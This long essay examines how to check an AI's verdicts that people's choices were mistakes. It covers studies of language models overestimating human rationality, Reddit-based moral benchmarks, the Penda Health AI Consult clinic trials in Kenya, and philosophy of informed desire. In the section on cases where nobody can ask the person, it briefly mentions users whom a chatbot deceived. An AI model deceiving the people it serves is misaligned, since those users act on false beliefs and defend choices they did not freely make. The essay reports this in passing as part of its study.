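Language models learn about people largely from what people write about each other, so they may interpret choices the way human observers do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested several 2024 models on two tasks.

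In the first task, the models judged 47 decisions in which someone chose one bundle of sweets over others, based on how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X instead of two other sweets suggests a stronger liking for it than taking X when nothing else is available. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked the same decisions and a version with electric shocks instead of sweets. Their rankings for the sweets correlated 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes choosers usually pick what they value most.

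In the second task, the models predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers compared both the predictions and people's actual choices with expected value, the average amount a gamble pays. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
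| GPT-4o's and people's interpretations of choices between sweets | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's and people's interpretations of choices between shocks | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices and the gamble with the higher expected value | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual choices | 0.61 |

GPT-4o thus interpreted choices almost exactly as human observers did, but predicted that people would follow expected value much more closely than they do. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions matched the human choices better than its predictions about humans had.

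But the two halves of that comparison come from different tasks. Nobody checked the interpretations of the sweets against what real choosers liked, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambles. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. This suggests that human observers would make the same kind of error as GPT-4o, but not that their error would be as large.

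*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared predictions by language models and human raters with how people really behaved in digital programmes that help them change their health habits. The models' predictions were about as good as the raters', but both differed from the real behaviour. The paper suggests that this gap comes from the difference between imagining an action and doing it, not from a weakness specific to language models. Some raters said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the people.

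Assuming that people are rational can distort verdicts about their mistakes in two opposite ways. If a model also assumes that someone wants the highest average payout, for example, it may classify every cautious choice as a mistake. A model that instead infers what the person wants from the choice may treat a mistake as a preference.

### Newer models

Newer models reason better, but that may make them less like the people they judge. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 correlated between 0.86 and 1 with expected value, compared with 0.14 for people. The figure for people is probably so low because people often depart from expected value on gambles of this kind. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models follow expected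 value more closely when they reason before answering.

Those two studies measured what models choose, but a model could be rational without expecting others to be. A guessing game tests their expectations more directly. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfect reasoners who expect everyone else to reason perfectly will all pick 0, but real people usually don't. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study in which five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played versions of 16 earlier experiments. The models took account of who they were playing, picking higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists, but they still tended to lose because they expected too much logic from their opponents.

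The newest models' errors are harder to explain by rationality alone. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the answers of real American households from their circumstances and past behaviour. One question was how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or give away. The median household said 5%, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted between 30% and 40%. In textbook theory, people should spend most of a permanent rise, so the models' predictions may have been biased towards that theory, though the study didn't test this.

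The same three models also predicted the most common outcome too often. In one task, half of a group of unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted this for at least 94% of them. Even so, across the tasks with numerical answers, Fable 5.1's error was 12% lower than the error from predicting no change.

Other tests suggest that models underestimate how much people differ. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used data from a field experiment in which job applicants chose between an ordinary office job and one with different working arrangements. As the difference in pay changed, the applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other because some valued flexibility more than others, but language models switched abruptly. A model that predicts everyone will switch at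 the same wage could easily label an applicant's choice a mistake when the applicant cared more about working from home.

Training models on records of individuals seems to help them predict a person's answers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict answers withheld from them, using the rest of what each person had said or written. Across 29 areas of behaviour, leading general-purpose models scored between 0.393 and 0.418 for accuracy, while a model trained on records of individuals scored 0.504. That is a clear improvement, but such a model could still often misjudge a particular person.

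### What crowds on Reddit judge

These tests measure what people choose but not whether they chose well. Researchers who want judgments of real decisions often use the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (2020) collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 reader judgments, with a median of eight judgments per story.

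*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) records the full spread of readers' opinions on each story instead of just the majority view, and scores their consensus from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement). The models it tested matched the readers well when the readers agreed, but much less well when they were divided. A high average score on such a benchmark may therefore depend heavily on how many of its cases people agree on.

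A bigger difficulty is that the forum's verdicts are about blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the options in its instructions to models: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the story leaves out necessary information. None of these options covers whether the choice served the writer's own values.

In one story's title, the writer asks about "not paying for my brother's graduate school". Readers might decide the writer did nothing wrong, because nobody owes a brother tuition. But if the writer cares more about family than about the money, refusing may have been a mistake. A man who cheats his business partner is clearly at fault, but if he cares only about getting rich, the fraud may have served his values well.

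The forum also gives readers only one side of the story, and they can see others' comments before writing their own, so their judgments aren't fully independent. A model that predicts those judgments accurately has learned something about a community's norms. This can help warn someone how others will see their behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model can identify which choices the person would call mistakes on reflection.

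### Two observers with the same sources

Even if a crowd answered the right question, a language model's agreement with it would add little evidence, because their judgments are not fully independent. Two witnesses' matching accounts of an accident are much less convincing if one heard the story from the other. A model trained on human text has learned how to interpret behaviour from the writing of people much like those in the crowd, and if the crowd comes from a public forum, the model's training data may even include the same discussions.

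Models also tend to do worse on questions that people find hard, according to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which gave 142 people and 46 models a test of everyday causal reasoning. People got 71% of the answers right on average. For one model, Gemma 4 12B, accuracy on different categories of question correlated 0.89 with people's. If models and the observers used as the reference standard also have the same blind spots about other people's motives, they will agree on many wrong verdicts.

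Suppose a model and 90% of a crowd say that a dieter who ate cake gave in to temptation. They may be right, or they may both be relying on a familiar story about diets. A more informative test would be to ask the observers to predict what the dieter will say after thinking it over, and then ask him. If their predictions are usually right for him and people like him, their agreement with the model is some evidence that the model is right. Disagreement can also be useful, because a verdict that almost no observer accepts needs a good explanation, such as a fact about the person that the observers didn't have.

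### When nobody can ask the person

Sometimes the person cannot answer, or cannot answer reliably. A woman may leave her savings to a new carer and die before anyone can ask her why. A patient may be unconscious. Someone whom a chatbot has deceived can answer, but will defend the choice for as long as the deception lasts. Defenders of third-party consensus can fairly reply that in these cases there would be no check at all without asking other people.

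The reply is strongest for deception, because outsiders can often establish the facts. Most of the deceived Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study expressed no regret. But if a user broke with his family to escape a conspiracy, an outsider who knows there was none can see that he acted on a false belief. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether he would have left his family anyway.

Research on relatives who speak for unconscious patients shows how to use other people's judgments without trusting them blindly. Researchers test the relatives of patients who can still answer, to learn roughly how often relatives are wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) suggested also predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar patients. This avoids relatives' tendency to project their own ideals onto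 the patient, but it will be wrong about anyone whose wishes are unusual.

Relatives' error rates in predicting patients' wishes, measured with patients who can answer, may not apply to patients who can't. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler says that relatives have the most trouble with scenarios in which the patient's mental state changes radically. He adds that people are also unsure what they would want themselves if they had, for example, Alzheimer's disease. In those cases, a relative may guess wrong because the patient has no settled wish to predict.

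## What happened when an AI's error verdicts were checked in clinics?

Medicine is a good place to check a machine's error verdicts, because nearly everyone involved wants the patient to get better. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to warn its clinicians about possible errors. Researchers have compared the tool's warnings with outside doctors' opinions, what the clinicians did next and how the patients fared.

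### Green, yellow and red

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the tool these officers have used since January 2025. When an officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends everything recorded so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

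- Green means no concerns. A tick appears and the officer need do nothing.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A message pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can leave the decision unchanged. If they change the record, the model checks it again. A red alert therefore gives the officer an informed chance to choose again, as in the lottery experiments, but with a patient waiting.

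In one case, an officer prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The officer removed the drug after a red alert that the tests had found no parasites for it to treat.

Penda had to decide how serious a fault should be to trigger a red alert. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. Penda's staff thought these details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so they made the threshold more lenient. In effect, they decided that many short histories could be improved but weren't mistakes, and that decision depended on how much time they thought a fuller history was worth.

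### Two studies of the same tool

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software produced alerts but hid them, so the researchers could count how often each group triggered one. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated a random sample of 5,666 records. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

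Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed with a randomised trial of 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and six Kenyan family doctors judged the results.

In the table, the first three rows come from Korom and colleagues and the other four from the trial.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
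|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings of records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Whether outsiders see fewer errors in the finished record |
| Ratings by a language model, GPT-4.1 | 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Whether another model sees fewer errors in the finished record |
| Visits with a red alert on a first draft | Fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool | Whether officers learn to avoid red alerts |
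| Panel's rating of 1,000 red alerts | 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | Whether the advice was sound |
| Officers' responses to those alerts | 19.5% followed fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all | What officers did |
| Panel's rating of those responses | 28.4% justified | Whether the panel approved of what officers did |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) | Whether patients did badly |

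The advice was nearly always sound, but officers seldom followed it fully, and the trial found no clear benefit to patients. These results are compatible because each row measures something different. None of them directly measures how many of the flagged decisions were mistakes.

### Doctors who disagree with each other

The reductions in errors are relative. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it, so even officers with the tool often fell short of the doctors' standards.

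The researchers also compared each record's last colour, whether shown or hidden, with a doctor's rating of the same record. Doctors found a treatment error in 68% of the records that ended on red for treatment, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. For the choice of tests, the colours were not clearly related to the ratings.

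The colours are therefore informative about diagnosis and treatment, but far from reliable if the doctors are right. More than half of the final red verdicts on diagnoses would be false alarms, and a third of the treatment plans marked green would contain an error.

The doctors may not be right, however. In about a quarter of cases, two doctors rated the same record. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For whether a treatment plan contained an error, kappa was 0.22. At this study's error rates, that means two doctors would agree on roughly 61% of records, compared with about 50% by chance. The doctors had received training, written examples of each score and regular sessions for questions. With this much disagreement between doctors, even flawless alerts would often conflict with a single doctor's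 opinion.

### Why language models saw a larger improvement

Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the doctors. GPT-4.1's verdicts showed larger improvements than the doctors' in both diagnosis and treatment. The verdicts from o3 showed a 19% reduction in treatment errors and a 16% reduction in diagnostic errors, the latter matching the doctors' figure. Chance could easily explain the small differences for diagnosis. It is less likely to explain the difference between GPT-4.1 and the doctors for treatment, because the doctors' 95% interval ran from 7% to 18% and GPT-4.1's from 19% to 24%.

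The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law may be responsible. This is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Officers with the tool had spent weeks writing records that a language model would check, and they may have learned what a language model will pass as well as what helps patients. Their notes also grew to about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for officers without the tool. If GPT-4.1 and o3 share GPT-4o's biases and blind spots, they would rate these records highly for the same reasons that GPT-4o passed them, and part of the extra improvement would come from errors the models have in common.

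A less worrying explanation is that the doctors' ratings were noisy. Suppose that errors fall from 50% of visits to 40%, a relative reduction of 20%, but that raters misjudge one record in five, in either direction. They will report errors in 50% and 44% of visits, a relative reduction of only 12%. Random mistakes can therefore make a real improvement look smaller, and a more consistent rater would detect more of it. The models did agree with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other.

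But noise alone doesn't explain the results well. The doctors disagreed about diagnoses nearly as much as about treatments, so noise should have hidden much of the improvement in diagnosis too, yet o3 found no more improvement there than the doctors did. The largest gap was in history-taking, where both models found about 46% fewer errors and the doctors found 32% fewer. That rating depends on how thoroughly the officer has written up the history and examination, so a bias toward fuller notes would affect it most. Both explanations may be partly true. The models' good overall agreement with the doctors doesn't rule out such a bias, because a model could match the doctors on most records and still rate those written with the tool's help too leniently.

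The fall in red alerts on first drafts is ambiguous in the same way. The rate stayed between 45% and 50% among officers without the tool, so those with it had clearly learned something, but it may have been either to avoid mistakes or to write records that GPT-4o would pass. The Kenyan panel also gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool, which is some reason to think that the improvement was not just in how language models rated the records. But the trial found no clear difference in how often feverish patients received the right decision about antibiotics, though that comparison included only 315 patients.

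### Sound advice about sound decisions

The panel's 91.8% is the most impressive figure in the table, but it measures the quality of the advice, and an alert can contain good advice even when no mistake was made. In the case of the child with diarrhoea, the alert also recommended rehydration, which the officer had already ordered, and watching the child's condition. A doctor could call that advice safe and appropriate even if she thought the original prescription was defensible.

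The panel's view of the officers' responses is closer to a judgment about mistakes. The panel found 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, although officers had completely ignored only 232 of the alerts. So in at least 484 of the unjustified responses, the officer had followed some or all of the advice. The panel considered only 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so it must usually have wanted officers to follow the advice more closely.

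This suggests the panel thought most of the alerts had identified something worth correcting. But its members could see the model's advice, and a fluent explanation may persuade a doctor as easily as anyone else. A better check would have been to show some of the doctors only the officer's first draft and ask whether it contained a mistake.

### What following an alert means

The officers' responses may not be a better guide to whether they endorsed the verdicts, because those responses depended heavily on how Penda managed the officers. In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, began coaching officers, and told each of them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate for officers with the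 tool fell to 20%.

Some officers had probably not seen or understood the alerts before. Others may have changed a decision to improve their ranking, without accepting that it was wrong. The trial offered no extra incentives, so its figures for following advice are less open to this objection.

People may also follow bad advice. For another study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get the tool's advice. They judged 115 of the model's replies harmful and thought clinicians had at least partly followed 67 of them (58%). They also saw a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, but after reading the advice, clinicians made changes that reduced or removed the risk in only 118 of these (22%).

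Clinicians thus seem to have followed harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. However, the researchers later re-examined the 37 replies that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that many reflected judgment calls. Most involved an omission by the model, such as not objecting to a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that kind of advice by changing nothing. Then the model and the clinician had made the same error, and their agreement was not evidence that the treatment was right.

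### Reasons for ignoring an alert

An officer may ignore an alert because they disagree with it, but there are many other possible reasons. In Korom and colleagues' study, some officers wrote up their notes late, so a patient might already have collected the medicine when the alert appeared. Officers also found it awkward to reverse a plan they had just explained to a patient. Dealing with alerts took time too. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

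One infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Early in the study, when this happened, the alerts did not always appear reliably, and the researchers could not establish whether the officer had seen them. A count of ignored alerts would include this case along with those in which an officer considered the advice and rejected it.

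Clinicians sometimes had good reasons to distrust the tool. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, spoke to 42 Penda staff about the version used in 2024. Some said it recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or departed from Kenyan guidelines. It could also mistake Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. If a model makes this mistake and also flags antibiotics prescribed for viral infections, it will raise a false alarm whenever someone prescribes Zefcolin for a cold. By 2025, Penda had added a line to the model's instructions explaining that Zefcolin is a cough syrup.

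### Too few patients did badly

Health outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of a record. Luck makes them a poor guide to a single decision, but it should mostly even out in a comparison of large groups.

In the trial, a treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. There were 102 failures among the 4,693 patients analysed in the group with the tool and 94 among the 4,654 in the other group. The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

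The interval around the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer, so detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

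The result therefore rules out a large benefit but provides little evidence about whether the verdicts were correct. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, even though the doctors in the earlier study had found errors in more than half of the treatment plans. Many of those errors must have been too minor to affect the outcome within two weeks, or must have had effects that the trial didn't measure. For instance, an unnecessary antibiotic may add to drug resistance without visibly harming the patient.

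### What the officers thought

Neither study asked officers to reflect on each flagged decision and say whether it had been a mistake. Korom and colleagues' survey asked only about the tool in general. Of the 57 officers with access to the tool, 36 replied. All 36 said it improved their care, and three quarters said the improvement was substantial, but they may still have rejected many individual alerts. The trial measured patients' satisfaction but didn't collect officers' judgments about their own decisions.

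Officers could give any of the tool's responses a thumbs up or thumbs down, which was the closest thing to such a judgment. They rated 12.5% of responses, and 94.5% of their ratings were positive. But those ratings included green responses, which found no fault, and an officer might also have approved of a useful reminder about a sound decision.

Because there was so little disagreement about the aim, the clinics also tested whether the AI could detect errors more than whether it could read people's values. Where aims did differ, a patient's satisfaction could be misleading. In a later analysis, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted medicine whether or not they needed it. An officer who prescribes a harmless but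 useless syrup to reassure a worried parent may know exactly what the guidelines recommend, and calling the prescription a mistake then requires a view about how much reassurance is worth.

One officer complained in the survey that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. This officer had considered the verdict and rejected it for a stated reason. To learn how often officers were right to reject alerts, researchers would have needed to collect such reasons for each alert and show them to the doctors who judged the records.

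## Does reflection lead to one answer?

Regret, re-choice, self-report and other people's opinions are all meant to show what someone would endorse on reflection, so they are useful only if there is something the person would endorse. In Penda's clinics this was a fairly safe assumption, because nearly everyone wanted the patient to recover. It is less safe when someone has to choose between two things they care about.

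Suppose a woman turns down a good job abroad to stay near her ageing parents, and a model tells her that staying was a mistake. She thinks about it for a week and agrees. If she had talked to other people that week, or had started by thinking about her father's health instead of her career, she might have disagreed. Her agreement would then depend on how she happened to spend the week, so it wouldn't show whether the model was right.

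### Advice from a better-informed self

Several philosophers have defined what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic. He named this process cognitive psychotherapy and required it to be free of value judgments, so nobody could tell the person what they ought to want. For example, a dieter's desire for cake is rational if he still wants it while keeping clearly in mind how it tastes and what it does to him.

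But people who know more also need different things. In a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. A fully informed version of this person already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up. If what is good for a person were whatever their fully informed self wanted for itself, looking up the times would not be good for the filmgoer.

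Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagined an ordinary person, A, and an adviser, A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no faults in his reasoning. The test is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that the adviser's wish only reflects those facts.

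On this view, there is an answer for the tests to find, and people can even find it by accident. Railton's dehydrated traveler, Lonnie, buys some 7-Up because it is familiar, feels better, and after several trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton expected people to generally be better judges of their own interests than others are, and to agree most about needs that everyone shares. That is more encouraging for verdicts about dehydration than for verdicts about jobs abroad.

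### Can one adviser judge every life?

To advise the woman, her better-informed self would have to compare a life at home with a life abroad. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. After ten years abroad, the woman might no longer understand what Sunday lunch with her parents had meant to her.

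The most plausible remedy Sobel found was an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. But remembering a life alongside many others may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. She might also decide, having known something close to perfection, that the life of the woman she advises is too limited to be worth living. And since people's outlooks change over time, the woman would have many ideal advisers, who might disagree.

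Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Suppose a woman constantly points out her friends' faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, compares this woman to someone who hates chocolate and is supposed to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her loves it. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity might have no stable character on which to base a preference for either.

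*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) makes a similar point about David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival nearby. A fully informed David might love music and want the actual David to go. But if the actual David has no feeling for music, it is hard to see why going would be good for him.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments work only against full information, because an adviser who knew only what the woman herself was capable of knowing would still be recognisably her. Fumagalli (2025) replies similarly in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defending the preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment but not those of an all-knowing self. In *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate, the writer gwern adds that Sobel's argument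 depends on an adviser who never errs. If some errors are acceptable, so are the rough comparisons between lives that people make all the time.

crazy88 and the co-author also distinguish between defining a person's good and estimating it. A definition has to be right in every case, but a machine needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, at different ages and with different histories, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. That would combine the many voices into one decision. But no member would have lived all the lives in question, and the result would depend on who got a seat.

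These replies are good enough for reflective endorsement, which requires informed and calm thought but not omniscience. Their drawback is that an adviser who doesn't know everything could still learn something that changes her mind, so her advice depends on which facts she has learned, and perhaps in what order.

### Where the thinking starts and stops

Railton thought we often know fairly well how one new fact would change someone's desires, so we might work out what A+ would want by adding facts one at a time. This gives a single answer only if the order of the facts doesn't affect the final result, which he admitted was a big "if". He also warned that informing people in order to discover their interests may change what they want.

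The woman's answer may depend on what she pictures first. She may see the job as a temptation to neglect her father if she starts by picturing him alone in hospital, but see his illness as a problem that phone calls and cheap flights could solve if she starts with the career she gave up. Her answer may also depend on whether she talks to a sister who stayed or to friends who left, and on whether she is cheerful or gloomy, since she could be either while calm. And if she changes her mind on Tuesday and changes it back on Friday, there may be no good reason to treat Friday's answer as final.

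The first answer can also shape the later ones. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) discusses what other researchers have called coherent arbitrariness, in which people make an arbitrary first choice and then keep related choices consistent with it. If the woman gives the same answer three times, she may have a settled view or may just be sticking to her first answer.

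McKenzie and colleagues also report experiments on how much the description of a choice affects what people choose. In one, participants read about a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. They also chose between the same programmes with the results described as deaths. Among the participants who passed a comprehension test, 71% took the certain option when they read about lives saved, but only 55% when they read about deaths. About a fifth gave different answers to the two versions.

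The researchers then showed people the versions side by side and asked them to rate, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer them differently. People who had answered differently gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. Reading arguments for and against hardly changed these ratings. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was "15% fat". When they saw both descriptions together and could revise their ratings, 15% of all participants did so. After reading arguments on both sides, only 2% made further changes.

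A description can change what people choose, and explaining this to them may not reverse the change. But arguments sometimes matter a great deal, as in Humphrey and Kruse's lottery experiment. How much the procedure matters therefore seems to depend on the question. McKenzie and colleagues don't compare different orders of the arguments, so we can't tell from their results how much the order matters.

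### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change what a person values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the decision to become a parent. People can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and by then they may care about different things. So they can't make the decision just by imagining how much they would enjoy each life.

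Moving abroad can have the same effect. Suppose the woman had taken the job. Before leaving, she cared most about being close to her family. Ten years later she cares most about her independence and thinks staying would have been a mistake. She may have reflected well both times. But she now approves of moving partly because the move changed what she cares about, just as Harman's teenage mother was glad because she had her son.

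One solution is to count only what she values now. *Remaining True to Ourselves*, an essay on dementia, describes one such view, the Presentist Model, in which a person's former values cannot affect her current interests. On this view, a verdict on one of the woman's choices could be wrong one year and right ten years later. Railton tied a person's interests to a particular time, but left open how to deal with interests that change.

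Another solution is to combine the two points of view. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a weighted average of what a person values at different times. Suppose that before the decision the woman would rate life at home 8 out of 10 and life abroad 5. If she stays, her values don't change, so staying scores 8. If she moves, she will come to rate life abroad 9. Giving a weight of w to her earlier values and 1 − w to her later ones, moving scores

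5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

Moving is therefore better only if w is less than a quarter. The formula shows what the disagreement depends on, but someone still has to choose w. The formula also assumes that a 9 from her later self means as much as a 9 from her earlier self, which is as hard to establish as it would be for two different people.

Testers may not need to settle this to judge an error verdict. If the woman could not have known how life abroad would change her, failing to foresee it was not a mistake. But she may have made a mistake by ignoring something she did know, for instance that she had been miserable on every long trip away from home.

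### When there is no preference to find

Even at a single moment, a person's values may not rank every pair of options. McKenzie and colleagues use this to defend people who respond to framing. They begin with the psychologist David Funder's 1987 distinction between an "error", which breaks a rule of rationality in an artificial task, and a "mistake", which is a failure that has consequences in ordinary life. For example, people misjudge the shapes of two tabletops in a well-known trick drawing because they see depth in it. That is an error, but seeing depth this way helps them judge real tables.

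Researchers usually draw this distinction to argue that a laboratory error need not lead to mistakes elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues go further and argue that most framing effects are not errors, partly because the choice of description carries information. Doctors are more likely to quote a survival rate than a death rate when they think well of a treatment, so a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up the doctor's opinion. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that this explains the disease problem, in which both programmes have the same kind of description.

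The other reason is that preferences may be incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. This differs from indifference. If the woman were exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, an extra $100 in salary would be enough to make her leave, but it may not be enough if her preferences are incomplete.

The same thing can happen when she compares two qualities. Suppose she scores each life out of 10 for closeness to family and for interesting work, and a point for family is worth somewhere between two and three points for work. Staying scores 5 on both.

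- A job that scores 4 for family and 6 for work is worse than staying, because one lost point for family outweighs one gained for work.
- A job that scores 4 for family and 7.5 for work is better if a family point is worth two work points (15.5 against 15), but worse if it is worth three (19.5 against 20).

If she has no more precise view of how much family matters, her values don't determine whether she should take the second job. She can choose either way without making a mistake, even if her choice depends on how someone describes the job. A conflict between principles can also leave a choice open. McKenzie and colleagues cite Sartre's story of a student who felt both a duty to leave and fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother, and had no further principle for choosing between them.

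Choices that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the woman swaps a job at home for one abroad that she neither prefers nor disprefers, then swaps that for a slightly worse version of her original job. Neither swap went against her values, but she ends up worse off. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can combine badly in the laboratory, but doubt that this happens much in everyday life, partly because people tend to stick to their first arbitrary choice. When it does happen, a model could be right that the series of choices was a mistake but wrong to call either choice a mistake on its own.

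It is also hard to tell a missing preference from one that the person hasn't yet worked out. Another $100 may not sway the woman in either case. More facts and time might help her discover a preference she already has, or might lead her to form a new one.

### Do language models notice an open question?

To avoid false alarms in such cases, a model has to identify when its information about someone's preferences doesn't settle a question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b do this. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures may be out of date.

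In one task, the models were given a list of items in order of a person's preference and had to pick which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose the woman ranks four things: living near her parents, interesting work, a garden and a short commute. She would prefer a bundle with her first and third choices to one with her second and fourth, because she ranks the first above the second and the third above the fourth. But if staying gives her the first and fourth and leaving gives her the second and third, the ranking doesn't settle which she would prefer, because that depends on how much more her parents matter to her than the other things.

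When the ranking determined the answer, the models were always right, except for one that scored 85% on one type of list. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, they recognised this in at most 20% of cases. Almost all their other answers followed the rule that the bundle with the single best item is better, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. A model that applied the same rule to the woman would conclude that leaving was a mistake, though her ranking doesn't imply that.

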